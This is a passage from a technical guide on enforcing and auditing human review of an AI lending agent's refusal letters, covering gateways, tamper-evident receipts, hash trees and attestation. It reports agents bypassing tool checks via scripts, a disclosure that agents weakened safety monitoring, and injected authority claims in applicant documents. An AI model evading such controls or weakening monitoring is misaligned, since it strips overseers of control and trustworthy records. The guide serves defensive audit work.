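Some labels also contain a legal judgment. Janssen's earlier working paper, *A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (2026), sorts decisions into solely automated, assisted and non-automated, following Article 22 of the GDPR. Janssen developed the scheme through a consultancy that sells AI governance services. A decision counts as assisted only if the human intervention meets six conditions. The default threshold for the intervention's duration is 60 seconds, which the paper calls a working presumption, not a statutory rule. An auditor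 who saw only the word "assisted" in the lender's log would have to accept both the threshold and the lender's application of it. Logging the times at which the reviewer opened and decided the case would let the auditor apply a stricter threshold.

A record can have every required field and still be useless. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) used software that checks a record's structure to test a format for recording individual decisions. The software rejected every record with a required section deleted, but it accepted one in which all 19 fields meant to explain the decision were empty. Brandes then looked at 25 real explanations that online platforms had filed under the EU's Digital Services Act for restricting content or accounts. A language model, whose grading Brandes checked, found that 18 of them had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled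 the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

Stricter software would reject blank fields, but it can't detect a plausible lie. Brandes wrote a false record that showed a split vote as unanimous, and it passed all four automated checks in the study. Only a comparison with another system's log would have exposed it. So the lender's worksheet needs more than one writer, and someone has to read a sample of the reviewers' reasons.

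### The lender's worksheet

The worksheet below uses Zhao's fields, with Brömme's assumptions added. The compliance officer would complete it before March begins.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person reviews every refusal." |
| Claim to check | Every refusal letter that the lender sent in March, on an application its agent decided, complied with the refusal review policy, version 4. |
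| Policy and version | Version 4: before the letter goes out, a credit officer with authority to overturn the refusal must open the application, record a decision to uphold the refusal and give a reason. The decision must include the hash of the letter. The agent's account cannot record decisions. |
| Actions and period | Refusal letters that left the lender from 1 to 31 March, whatever the date of the agent's decision. Offers of a smaller loan are not refusals. |
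| First record and writer | Agent log, which the agent's software writes: application number, outcome and time of each decision. |
| Second record and writer | Review log, which the review system writes: application number, reviewer, the reviewer's authority at that time, times of opening and decision, reason, and letter hash. |
| Third record and writer | Dispatch log, which the letter-dispatch system writes: application number, letter type, letter hash and time of sending. |
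| Contradicted if | The dispatch log shows an in-scope letter, and a review log that is complete for the relevant time contains no earlier, valid review of it. |
| Supported if | The dispatch log covers every in-scope letter, and each letter matches an earlier, valid review. |
| Undecidable if | Neither condition holds. The auditor names the missing record. |
| Assumptions | Every refusal letter leaves through the dispatch system. The clocks agree. Reviewers don't share accounts. |
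| Out of reach | What the reviewer understood, whether the refusal was right, and who is legally responsible. |

The letters to check come from the dispatch log, because a refusal reaches the applicant only when the letter is sent. The agent log shows which of those applications the agent decided and can also reveal refusals that never led to a letter. Only the review log can show that a review took place. All three systems belong to the lender, so the worksheet is better at catching a careless lender or a misbehaving agent than a lender determined to hide something.

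Suppose March ends with 9,060 letters in the dispatch log and 9,000 valid reviews, and the 60 unmatched letters all went out on the Sunday when the review queue was down. If the agent made all 60 refusals during the outage and the review system was accepting no entries, nobody could have recorded a review before the letters left, so the March claim is contradicted, as in state C. If reviewers worked normally that day and the system later lost their entries, the 60 letters are undecidable, as in state D, and so is the March claim, even though the other 9,000 letters complied. The compliance officer needs the system's outage records to tell these cases apart before answering the regulator.

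"Contradicted" is also a blunt verdict, because it would be the same for 60 missing reviews or 6,000. Zhao deliberately leaves aside materiality, which is how large a failure must be to matter. Brömme measures scale with the coverage ratio *C* = *M* / *N*, where *N* is the number of events that should have left a record and *M* is the number of those with a valid record. For the lender, *C* is 9,000 / 9,060, or about 99.3%. Brömme warns against taking *N* from the log under examination, because events with missing records are then left out of both *N* and *M*. If the lender counted expected reviews from its own review log, it would get 9,000 / 9,000, or 100%.

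The lender should give the regulator both the verdict and the ratio. It fixed the period before March began, so it can't now exclude that Sunday and call the claim supported. If the outage records confirm the failure, it can report that the claim failed for 60 letters on one day and explain why.

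## Place the control where no action can avoid it

The lender's 60 unreviewed letters went out because its systems could send refusals without putting them through the review queue. Better records would only have exposed the problem sooner. To prevent it, the lender needs an *enforcement point*, a component that every refusal must pass through before the letter is sent and where the control can stop the letter.

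Computer security has had a test for such components since the 1970s. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. The study recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

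- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

One commercial operating system of the time failed because it suspended its memory checks while most of its own code ran. That code had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

### The three conditions for an AI agent

"Always invoked" has to mean that the check runs on every route to an effect. The lender might put a check on the agent's "send letter" tool and also let the agent run scripts. A script could then bypass the check and send the same letter by uploading a file to the postal contractor. The compliance officer should therefore start by listing every way a letter can be sent. Anderson adds that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other two conditions. If a nightly batch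 job is allowed to send letters unchecked, an auditor has to examine that job as closely as the check.

To meet the tamper-proof condition, the lender must ensure that the agent can't edit the policy, mark a review as done, change the gate's settings or stop the gate from running. In *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, the agent may request an action but may not change the policy or issue approvals. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, which is a good reason to keep a control outside the agent's authority.

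The size condition rules out a language model as the gate, because nobody can analyse how it would respond to every input. A program that checks whether a refusal has an earlier, valid review could be short enough to read in an afternoon. *Agenra* goes further by including mathematical proofs about the functions in its core.

Such proofs don't cover rules that somebody forgot to write. *NOMOS* (2026) compiled written customer-service policies into gates on an agent's tool calls. The share of the agent's changes that violated policy fell 26-fold in an airline test and 4.5-fold in a retail test. Of the 40 violations the retail gate let through, 21 were of two clauses missing from the compiled rules.

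### Four places to put the check

The lender could put its rule in any of four places:

| Placement | At the lender | What can go round it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | "Never send a refusal before a person has reviewed it" | The model, by ignoring or misreading it | Anyone who can edit the prompt and, in effect, anyone whose text the agent reads |
| Code inside the agent's software | A function that runs before the "send letter" tool | Scripts and other programs that the agent starts | The team that builds the agent, and the agent if it can edit its own files |
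| Gateway between the agent and its tools | A separate server that receives every tool request | Any tool the agent can reach directly, for example with a password it holds | The team that runs the gateway |
| System that carries out the effect | A dispatch system that rejects refusals without a valid review | A second way of sending letters | The team that runs the dispatch system |

An instruction in the prompt does reduce violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 broke a policy it had not seen in more than 98% of the test episodes designed to provoke violations. With the policy in its prompt, it broke the policy in 13% to 15% of them. At that rate, the lender could not justify saying "every refusal". A separate model trained to guard the agent reduced the rate to about 8%.

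The agent also reads documents from applicants, and one of them could include a claim that the head of credit has waived reviews. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) points out that a model can't verify a claim of authority from the text alone. Putting the rule in a prompt also leaves no evidence that it ran.

Code inside the agent's software is more dependable, but it only checks actions that pass through it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several placements of the control on 190 recorded agent runs, 114 of which broke a rule. Pattern-matching on tool calls led to the right outcome in 45.3% of the runs, and a model that screened requests did so in 48.4%. Both caught almost no forbidden acts that happened inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. Enforcement in the operating system, which can track the programs that a script starts,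 led to the right outcome in 75.8% of the runs and slowed the work by 1.9% to 8.4%.

Actions can still avoid the control if only the decision is moved out of the agent's software. The system in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) consults a cloud service from a hook in the agent's framework, so an action that avoids the hook never reaches the service. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, also intercept actions from within the agent's framework and decide on them elsewhere. Their guarantee requires the monitor to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect and to receive accurate facts.

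Even the operating system cannot observe every effect, because many happen on another machine. In a second test by Zheng and colleagues, 106 tasks ended in unsafe behaviour without enforcement. Their system stopped the unsafe behaviour in 78 of them. Some of the other 28 involved changes inside a separate service, such as a database, that the agent's operating system could not observe.

A gateway covers remote tools if the agent has no other way to reach them. In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe a working system that checks the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product and enforces its rules in the layer that handles tool calls. They prove that a review of a case's records gives the right answer about compliance if every tool call went through that layer. If a script calls a tool directly, the same review can pass a case that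 broke the rules, which they call the dominant practical failure.

A control is strongest in the system that carries out the action, because an agent that evades every other check still needs that system to act. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, an opinion post on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, distinguishes advice that an application can ignore from a key that it can't do without. If the dispatch system prints a refusal letter only when it receives a signed review for that exact letter, an agent that skips the review can't get the letter printed. But the dispatch system has little information about how the agent reached its decision, so rules about which documents the agent may read still belong at the gateway, and the lender can use both controls.

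None of the placements helps if the agent misuses a permission it has. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, an external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records and allowed no deletion outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials. In 31 of a further 42 trials, the agent deleted files that it was allowed to delete but shouldn't have. Likewise, a refusal that a reviewer approved without reading would pass the lender's gate.

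### What happens at the gateway

Suppose the agent asks to send a refusal letter. The gateway then goes through four steps:

1. **Identify the action.** The gateway establishes which account is asking, which tool it wants and with what arguments. Here these include the application number, the letter type and the hash of the letter. It should take the letter type from the decision on file, because the agent could label a refusal as a request for information. Agents that type commands instead of calling named tools are harder to check. *Tether* (2026) watches the requests that their programs make to the operating system and infers actions such as reading, copying or uploading a file.
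2. **Load the policy.** The gateway selects the approved version in force at that moment, computes its hash and compares this with the hash recorded at approval.
3. **Decide.** In the scheme that Palumbo and colleagues use, one rule that denies the action outweighs any number that allow it. If no rule applies, a default decides.
4. **Release or block.** The gateway passes the request to the dispatch system or refuses it, and issues a receipt either way.

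The receipt should contain the policy's version and hash. An auditor can then repeat the decision using the same rules and facts, which is the kind of test the PCAOB standard ranks highest.

A matching hash shows which rules the gateway applied, but they may be the wrong rules. At the credit company that Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new version of the rules was still awaiting approval, so the agent kept demanding the check from people who no longer needed it. Internal audit discovered this, not the system's own monitoring. Guda and colleagues suggest treating a newer version that awaits approval as a warning, and sending the affected cases to a person until someone approves that version.

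When the gateway blocks an action, it should tell the agent why. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of the violations their system detected when it received an explanation, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic refusal. *Kairos* (2026), which holds an agent's outgoing actions until a monitor has checked them, notes that an agent that doesn't know about a refusal may carry on as if the action had happened.

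### When the gate can't decide

A gate may be unable to reach a decision because it has crashed, its policy won't load, or the review database is too slow to answer. The gate *fails closed* if the action then stops, and *fails open* if the action goes ahead. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic argument for failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): a system should grant access only when a rule permits it, rather than whenever no rule forbids it.

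If the lender's dispatch system had failed closed on that Sunday in March, the 60 letters would have waited until Monday. A day's delay to a refusal letter rarely matters. For other actions, stopping is more dangerous than proceeding. If an agent freezes stolen bank cards and its policy check goes down, failing closed leaves the thief with a working card. The lender should therefore set the behaviour for each type of action in the policy and then test it. The written policy may have no effect if a programmer has added a line that catches a timeout and carries on, because that line makes the gate fail open.

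Requests for human approval also need a time limit. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a system for recording and limiting what agents do on a personal computer, treats an approval request that times out as a rejection. When a person approves a request, the system checks the agent's permissions again, since they may have changed during the wait.

The lender will sometimes want an emergency override, perhaps because a legal deadline falls during an outage. By Anderson's reasoning, the override is part of the security apparatus, so it should be a route through the gate that only named people can open, for listed letters, with a reason and an expiry time. The agent's account should have no access to it. Version 4 of the review policy has no emergency exception, so a letter sent under an override would contradict the lender's claim for March. If the lender wants an exception, it has to write one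 into the policy before the month begins and report how often it used the exception.

Retries cause subtler errors. Suppose the gateway approves a letter, the dispatch system prints it and the confirmation gets lost. The agent tries again, and the applicant receives two letters after only one review. To prevent this, the lender can give each letter a unique identifier and let each review release only one letter. A repeated request with the same identifier would return the first request's result, and an edited letter would need a new review because its hash would be different. *Agenra* is similarly cautious in limiting how often an agent may act. It counts an approved attempt against the limit even if nobody knows whether the attempt succeeded.

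Auditors also need to count attempted actions separately from completed ones. In the airline test in *NOMOS*, the agent behind the gate made 116 changes and the gate refused 226 attempts, so a log of only the completed changes would have made the agent look well behaved.

### Proof of Execution and other measured systems

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) combines a gateway with a check at the point of effect. A planner, normally a language model, proposes an action. The gateway allows or denies it under a "contract", which fixes what the agent may do, under which policy and for how long. An effector carries out allowed actions, and only the effector has the credentials to change anything. A recorder signs each event and links it to the previous one.

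Every change within an agreed boundary has a record if only the effector's credentials can make changes there, the effector must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change, and the recorder's signing key is safe. An ordinary log doesn't guarantee this, because software can act first and write the entry later or never. At the lender, the dispatch system would be the effector, and the boundary would have to include every way of sending a letter.

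When a run ends, a validator checks its record for five things:

- The gateway authorised the run under a valid contract that nobody had revoked.
- The gateway allowed each effect, and the effect stayed within what it allowed.
- No effect followed from an action that the gateway had denied.
- The hashes and signatures verify, in the right order.
- The software versions and inputs match those declared for replaying the run.

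The system issues a certificate only if all five hold. Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often an attacker could pass these checks although the system had broken one of its guarantees. The probability is at most

*c* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃

where *c* covers forged signatures and hash collisions, *e*₁ is the chance that an effect escapes the record, *e*₂ the chance that an input goes undeclared, and *e*₃ the chance that the recorder's clock runs backwards. Good cryptography makes *c* negligible but does nothing for the other three, which depend on how carefully the deployer manages its passwords, software and clocks. For the lender, *e*₁ matters most. One leaked dispatch password would be enough to send letters without a record.

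Rhodes and Kang, of the company AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on a single machine. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which increased the time for a single action by 65.9%, from 4.1 milliseconds, but the time for a batch of 50 run in parallel by only 4.4%. They then injected 10,000 writes that bypassed the gateway and, separately, made 10,000 alterations to records. The validator rejected every one and accepted all the untouched records. They write that this confirms the mechanism, not the security of the system. The validator could detect the bypassing writes because they still appeared in the record without a valid gateway decision. It would have missed a write that left no record.

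Zhang's system is about as fast, with a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, but it is a weaker control. The agent runs commands itself and reports the results afterwards, so the record contains whatever the agent claims. The system also doesn't log attempts that it refuses for exceeding the agent's permissions, so an auditor couldn't see an agent testing its limits. Anyone with full administrator rights can stop the system or rewrite its storage.

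The lender's agent handles about one application a minute, so even the 39.8 milliseconds that a policy check took in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) would go unnoticed. Blocking legitimate work can be a bigger problem. When Palumbo and colleagues added their monitor to an agent on a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions, the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. A narrow rule such as "no refusal letter without a review" should block far less legitimate work than a rule about everything an agent has read.

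### Planted test actions

A gate that has stopped working can look the same as a gate with nothing to block, so the lender can test it with made-up cases. Once an hour, a tester submits a made-up application that leads to a refusal and tries to send the letter without a review, which the gate should block. The tester also sends a made-up refusal that has a valid review, which the gate should let through, because a gate that blocks everything would pass the first test. The tester should repeat both tests on every route that letters can be sent by.

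The made-up applicants need an address that leads back to the lender, in case the gate fails. Neither the agent nor the gate should be able to recognise the tests, so the tester should share the list of them only with the auditor. With one reviewed test letter an hour, a single route would add 744 letters to the dispatch log in March, and the lender's count of real refusals should exclude them.

If the gate blocks the test letters at 9:00 and 10:00, it was working on that route at those two times, but it may have failed in between. Anderson was similarly cautious about "tiger teams", groups who test a system's security by trying to break in. He argued that if they fail, the system's security is still unknown. But a test letter that gets through proves that the gate failed on that route, and the lender can then look for real letters that went out unreviewed, starting from the time of the last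 blocked test.

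## Write records that survive crashes and later edits

To find letters that got past a broken gate, the lender has to search the receipts its gateway issued. These receipts need the right fields, and they have to survive server crashes and later attempts to change them.

### What a receipt must contain

The gateway's receipt for one refusal letter on 12 March might look like this:

| Field | Content | What an auditor can do with it |
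|---|---|---|
| Action identifier | The letter's unique number | Find the same letter in the review and dispatch logs |
| Commitment to the arguments | Hash of the application number, letter type and letter text | Check which letter the decision covered |
| Policy hash | Hash of the review policy, version 4 | Repeat the decision under the same rules |
| Decision | "Allowed", with the number of the review | Look up the review that the gateway relied on |
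| Sequence number | 3,412 | Notice if receipt 3,411 or 3,413 is missing |
| Time | 12 March, 10:02:15 | Check that the review came first |
| Signer | The gateway's key identifier and signature | Confirm that the gateway's key signed these fields |

Published formats don't all include these fields. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) proposes a compact receipt with a hash of the request, the outcome, the time and the signer's public key. But the receipt has no sequence number, and it identifies policies only by name, so two versions of a policy could look the same. Verifiers must reject receipts with unknown fields, so the lender couldn't simply add the missing ones.

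*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) defines a fuller format, which lists credit decisions as a type of action. It records separately when the action finished, when the operator's software captured it and when an outside custodian accepted the record. If the custodian accepted a record hours after the action, somebody had hours to edit it. However, the format describes finished actions, and the gateway's receipt has to exist before the letter goes out. The lender therefore needs two entries for each letter, one for the gateway's decision and one for what the dispatch system then did.

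### Save the receipt, then release the letter

Programs often write their logs in the background to save time. Suppose the gateway allows a letter, the dispatch system prints it, and the gateway's server loses power before the receipt reaches the disk. The letter is then in the post with no receipt. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that no queue or cryptographic proof removes this gap. A crash can erase the evidence unless the action waits until the receipt is stored.

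Even a finished write may not be safe, because operating systems hold new data in memory for a while. A program can force the data onto the disk, which is called synchronising, but this is slow. Beshane measured the cost with RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype that checks requests against a policy and signs a receipt for each decision. These are the results on an Apple M4 Pro with four workers sending requests at once:

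| What happens before the reply | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Check and signed receipt, still in memory | 0.14 ms | about 27,000 |
| Check and signed receipt, synchronised to disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

Synchronising cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The prototype could still process the lender's 40,000 monthly applications in under three minutes, so the lender has no reason to choose the faster, unsynchronised mode. Much of the 16 milliseconds was spent queueing, because the prototype writes one receipt at a time to keep them in order. With a single worker the median was about 4 milliseconds, which is closer to what the lender would see at one application a minute.

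The receipt includes a field that records whether the synchronisation finished, so an auditor can tell a saved receipt from one that was only in memory. If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence. After a restart, it discards a half-written final entry but will not open a log that is damaged anywhere else or is missing a sequence number. Opening, checking and sorting 100,000 records took just under a second.

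The released code for the first version of Beshane's system did not reproduce the performance claimed for it. The claims for the second version are smaller, and its tests cover one simple policy on one machine. Its guarantee depends on the disk and operating system working as documented. It doesn't cover disk loss, so the lender needs a copy of the records on another machine.

Saving the receipt first can cause the opposite error. If the system crashes before sending the letter, it leaves a receipt for a letter that never went out. This is much less serious, because the lender can see that the dispatch log has no matching letter and send it on Monday.

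### From a hash chain to a Merkle tree

Once the receipts are on disk, the next task is to make later changes visible. A hash chain does this with the following formula:

*h*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, *c*ₙ is the hash of receipt *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous link, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The first link uses a string of zeros in place of a previous one. Because each link depends on the one before it, an edit to receipt 3,412 changes *h*₃₄₁₂ and every later link. Emirdag also includes the time and the agent's identifier in each link, so an auditor can check the order of events without seeing the contents.

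The last entry in a chain is the most vulnerable to undetected tampering because no later entry depends on it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a recorder for AI agents by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event.

Chains are also inefficient for proving that a single receipt is in the log. Suppose the log has 6,012 receipts on the evening of 20 March, and an auditor who trusts the final link wants to check receipt 3,412. The lender would have to supply the hashes of all 2,600 later receipts, about 83 kilobytes, so that the auditor could recompute the chain to its end.

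A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by hashing in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the standard construction. With four receipts it works like this:

1. Put a 0 in front of each receipt and hash it. Call the results A, B, C and D.
2. Join A and B, put a 1 in front, and hash that to get AB. Do the same with C and D to get CD.
3. Join AB and CD, put a 1 in front, and hash that. The result is the *root*.

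To prove that receipt 3 is in the tree, the lender supplies the receipt, D, and AB. The auditor hashes the receipt to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If that root matches the one the auditor already trusts, the receipt is in the tree. The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of joined hashes as a receipt.

Each added level doubles the number of receipts the tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Because 6,012 is between 2¹² (4,096) and 2¹³ (8,192), a proof in a tree of 6,012 receipts needs at most 13 hashes, or 416 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof for receipt 3,412 needs all 13. Twelve come from the 12 levels of the full subtree that holds the first 4,096 receipts, and one covers the other 1,916.

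The same tree also gives a *consistency proof*, which shows that today's log begins with exactly yesterday's receipts, in the same order. For 6,012 receipts, the proof needs at most 14 hashes. This computation is fast. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds, and checking one receipt against it took 4 microseconds.

### Checkpoints and witnesses

A root is useful only if the auditor gets it from a place where the lender can't change it later. The lender therefore signs the root, the number of receipts and the time, and sends this checkpoint to an outside party, called a witness. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) sets out rules for doing this while keeping the log private. The witness receives only hashes and can't read a single letter, but it learns how many entries the log has and how often checkpoints arrive.

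Under Mih's rules, a lender that publishes checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them, so that a late one is a warning. It must name its witnesses, and a witness it runs itself counts only as a backup. It can't claim any outside protection for receipts written since the last checkpoint that a witness confirmed.

The witness must compare each new checkpoint with the last one *it accepted itself*. Each checkpoint refers to the one before it, and a proof links the two, but a lender with two versions of its log could produce valid pairs for both. If the new checkpoint doesn't fit the last accepted one, the witness must refuse to sign and treat the mismatch as evidence that somebody changed the log. A service that only timestamps checkpoints proves that each one existed by a certain time, but not that they form a single history.

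### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

The best-known use of these trees is on the web. A website proves its identity with a certificate, so an authority that issues a false one can let an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any that it didn't request. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator could show different logs to different readers, and they leave the remedy to other work. The *tlog cosignature* specification describes one remedy, in which readers can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust a log.

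The lender can use the mathematics behind certificate logs, but those logs work because thousands of site owners have a reason to search them. The lender can't publish its refusals for applicants to browse, so someone with access has to search the records.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has a working group called SCITT that is extending the idea beyond certificates. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an organisation signs a statement, and a separate "transparency service" logs it and returns a proof. SCITT calls this proof a receipt too, but it shows only that the service logged the statement. The architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026.

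The rest is unfinished. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, in late November 2026 the standard interface for these services was with the editors, and the steering group was due to consider one format for their proofs on 17 December. The working group had just taken on a draft about the type of tree that Mih's proposal uses. The page lists 39 related drafts outside the group's programme, about half of which mention AI or agents in their titles. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the proposals by Mih, Emirdag and Chueayen all began that way. A lender can ask a supplier to follow the architecture today, but there is no agreed standard for an AI agent's receipts.

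### Is a blockchain worth it?

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend, so no single company can secretly rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues group an agent's events into batches and build a Merkle tree for each. They then publish to a blockchain a 32-byte value that commits to that batch and all earlier ones. They don't put the contents of any event on the blockchain.

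Publishing 1,000 values, enough for 100,000 events in batches of 100, would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum itself or $2.30 on a secondary network that settles on Ethereum. These estimates apply assumed prices to the computing charge measured on a test network. At the same rates, hourly checkpoints throughout March would require the lender to publish 744 values, which would cost about $5,100 on Ethereum or $1.70 on the secondary network.

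Cost is therefore no obstacle on the cheaper network, but the lender gains little. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is justified when two organisations have a dispute but did not agree beforehand on a neutral record-keeper. A lender and its supervisor already know each other, and the supervisor can name a witness. The researchers accept that an agreed log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler in such cases, and they did not test their system against either.

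Even with a blockchain, some prior agreement is necessary, because an auditor has to know which account is the lender's official one. Otherwise, the lender could publish from two accounts and later point to whichever suits it. The lender also has to keep the receipts and proofs, because without them the published values prove only that a log existed, not what was in it.

### Hashes that give away personal data

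Although a hash can't be reversed, someone can still find the input by hashing guesses until one matches. Suppose an employee of the audit firm has the receipt for a neighbour's refusal and knows the neighbour's name, address and application number. If the lender's letters follow a template with, say, twenty standard reasons, the employee can write all twenty letters, hash each one and see which matches. Chueayen warns of this problem and would treat a request's hash as potentially personal data.

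The remedy is a *salt*, a long random value that the lender creates for each receipt and hashes together with the letter. Without the salt, the employee can't test any guess. The dispatch system needs the same salt to produce a matching hash, so the review system has to pass it along with the letter. The lender stores the salt with the letter, outside the log, and gives both to an auditor who needs to check that case. When the letter's retention period ends, the lender deletes both. The hash stays in the log, so the chain and the tree still verify, but no one can use the hash to test guesses.

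Chueayen suggests using a secret key instead of a salt, but outsiders then can't reproduce the hash. If the lender used one key for every letter and revealed it to settle one case, anyone with the key could again test guesses about the other letters against their hashes. Emirdag's format has a related weakness. When an operator removes a sensitive field from a record, the format keeps a plain hash of the original value. A field such as marital status has only a handful of possible values, so anyone with the record could recover the original by hashing each one.

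Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key, so an operator can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor. The system computes those keys from one batch key, which saves storage but complicates deletion. Anyone with the batch key can recreate a key that the operator has destroyed, so permanently erasing one applicant's details requires destroying or replacing the batch key. Independent random salts avoid this problem, but the lender must then back up 9,000 of them a month and eventually delete them, including from the backups.

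### What can still go wrong

Staff can falsify log entries before the next checkpoint is sent. If the lender sends a checkpoint every midnight and its staff discover on Sunday afternoon that 60 letters went out unreviewed, they have until midnight to insert 60 false reviews with morning times and recompute the chain. With hourly checkpoints, a false entry for 10:00 would have to appear after the 15:00 checkpoint in the log, where an auditor would notice it. Mih puts the window for backdating at the declared interval plus the time the witness takes to respond. The interval should be set in time rather than in number of entries, because entries may accumulate slowly. In the tests of Agent Flight Recorder, 100 events were assumed to take 100 seconds, but 100 refusals would take the lender about eight hours.

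The lender could fork the log, showing one version to the regulator and another to its auditor, each with valid hashes and signatures. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried this at ten positions. They detected none of the forks from the logs alone, but detected all ten when they compared the logs with the published values. Requiring a majority of witnesses to sign every checkpoint also guards against forks. If three of five must sign, any two versions share at least one witness, and an honest witness won't sign both. The lender could still run a second log under a different name, so the regulator needs a list of the logs that count.

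**Restoring an old backup.** If the lender restores Saturday's backup, Sunday's receipts disappear. The restored log is a genuine earlier version with no gaps, so it would pass Beshane's checks. A witness that holds Sunday's checkpoint could detect that the log used to be longer. Restoring a backup is also an ordinary response to a broken disk, so the lender should tell its witnesses when it restores one and which receipts it lost.

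**Stolen keys.** An intruder who steals the gateway's signing key can produce false receipts from then on. The key doesn't help the intruder change receipts covered by an earlier checkpoint, because the new history wouldn't match the checkpoint the witnesses hold. Under Mih's rules, the old key announces its replacement in the log, so a thief could also announce a replacement. The lender therefore needs another way to reach its witnesses after a theft. Auditors must get the gateway's public key from somewhere other than the receipt, since a forger can sign a false receipt with their own key and attach the matching public key.

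**False entries with valid signatures.** Witnesses see only hashes, so they will confirm a checkpoint that covers a false review. Registering a statement under the IETF architecture likewise proves only who made it. The IETF's *Disclosure Evidence* (2026) notes that hash chains cannot detect that a record was never created. If somebody replaces the gateway's software with a version that approves everything, the new version can keep signing with the same key, and its receipts will still verify.

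## Prove which code ran

To show that nobody has swapped the gateway's software, the lender can run the gateway in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the administrator's tools. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, a TEE's guarantees also depend on remote attestation, which lets a remote party check which code the TEE loaded.

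### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, defines the standard vocabulary. The *attester*, here the lender's gateway server, produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks that evidence. The *relying party*, here the regulator, uses the verifier's result to make a decision. The verifier also needs the chip maker's assurance that the hardware is genuine, and a list of the measurements (hashes that identify code) that approved software should have.

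One organisation can hold several of these roles. If the lender were both attester and verifier, the regulator would have only the lender's word that the check succeeded. The regulator should therefore run the verifier itself or choose who does.

For the gateway, attestation has five steps:

1. The lender gives the auditor the gateway's source code. The auditor builds the program and computes its measurement.
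2. The lender's server measures the program as it loads. This often happens in layers, with fixed code in the chip measuring the next program before starting it, and so on up to the gateway.
3. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the nonce. The chip maker's certificates link the signing key to a genuine chip.
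5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the auditor's.

The first step is often the hardest because building the same source code twice can produce slightly different files, which have different hashes. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that fully reproducible builds are still unusual. A common substitute is a build service that certifies which source a program came from, but the auditor must then trust that service.

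The measurement must also cover the settings. Suppose the gateway has a test mode that logs unreviewed letters but lets them through. If the lender can turn it on with a setting that the measurement omits, the approved program will pass attestation with its check disabled. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of omission when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing. The lender should include the hash of its review policy in the measurement, along with every setting that could weaken the gate.

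Even a complete measurement only identifies the program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's TEE technology, points out that the hardware will correctly report the measurement of a program with a back door. Someone still has to read the code and decide whether to approve it.

### Tie the statement to one letter

The five steps identify the program that the server loaded, but not the letters it handled.

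To link the statement to a letter, the gateway can add its own data to what the hardware signs. It computes

*d* = H(*x* ‖ *r*)

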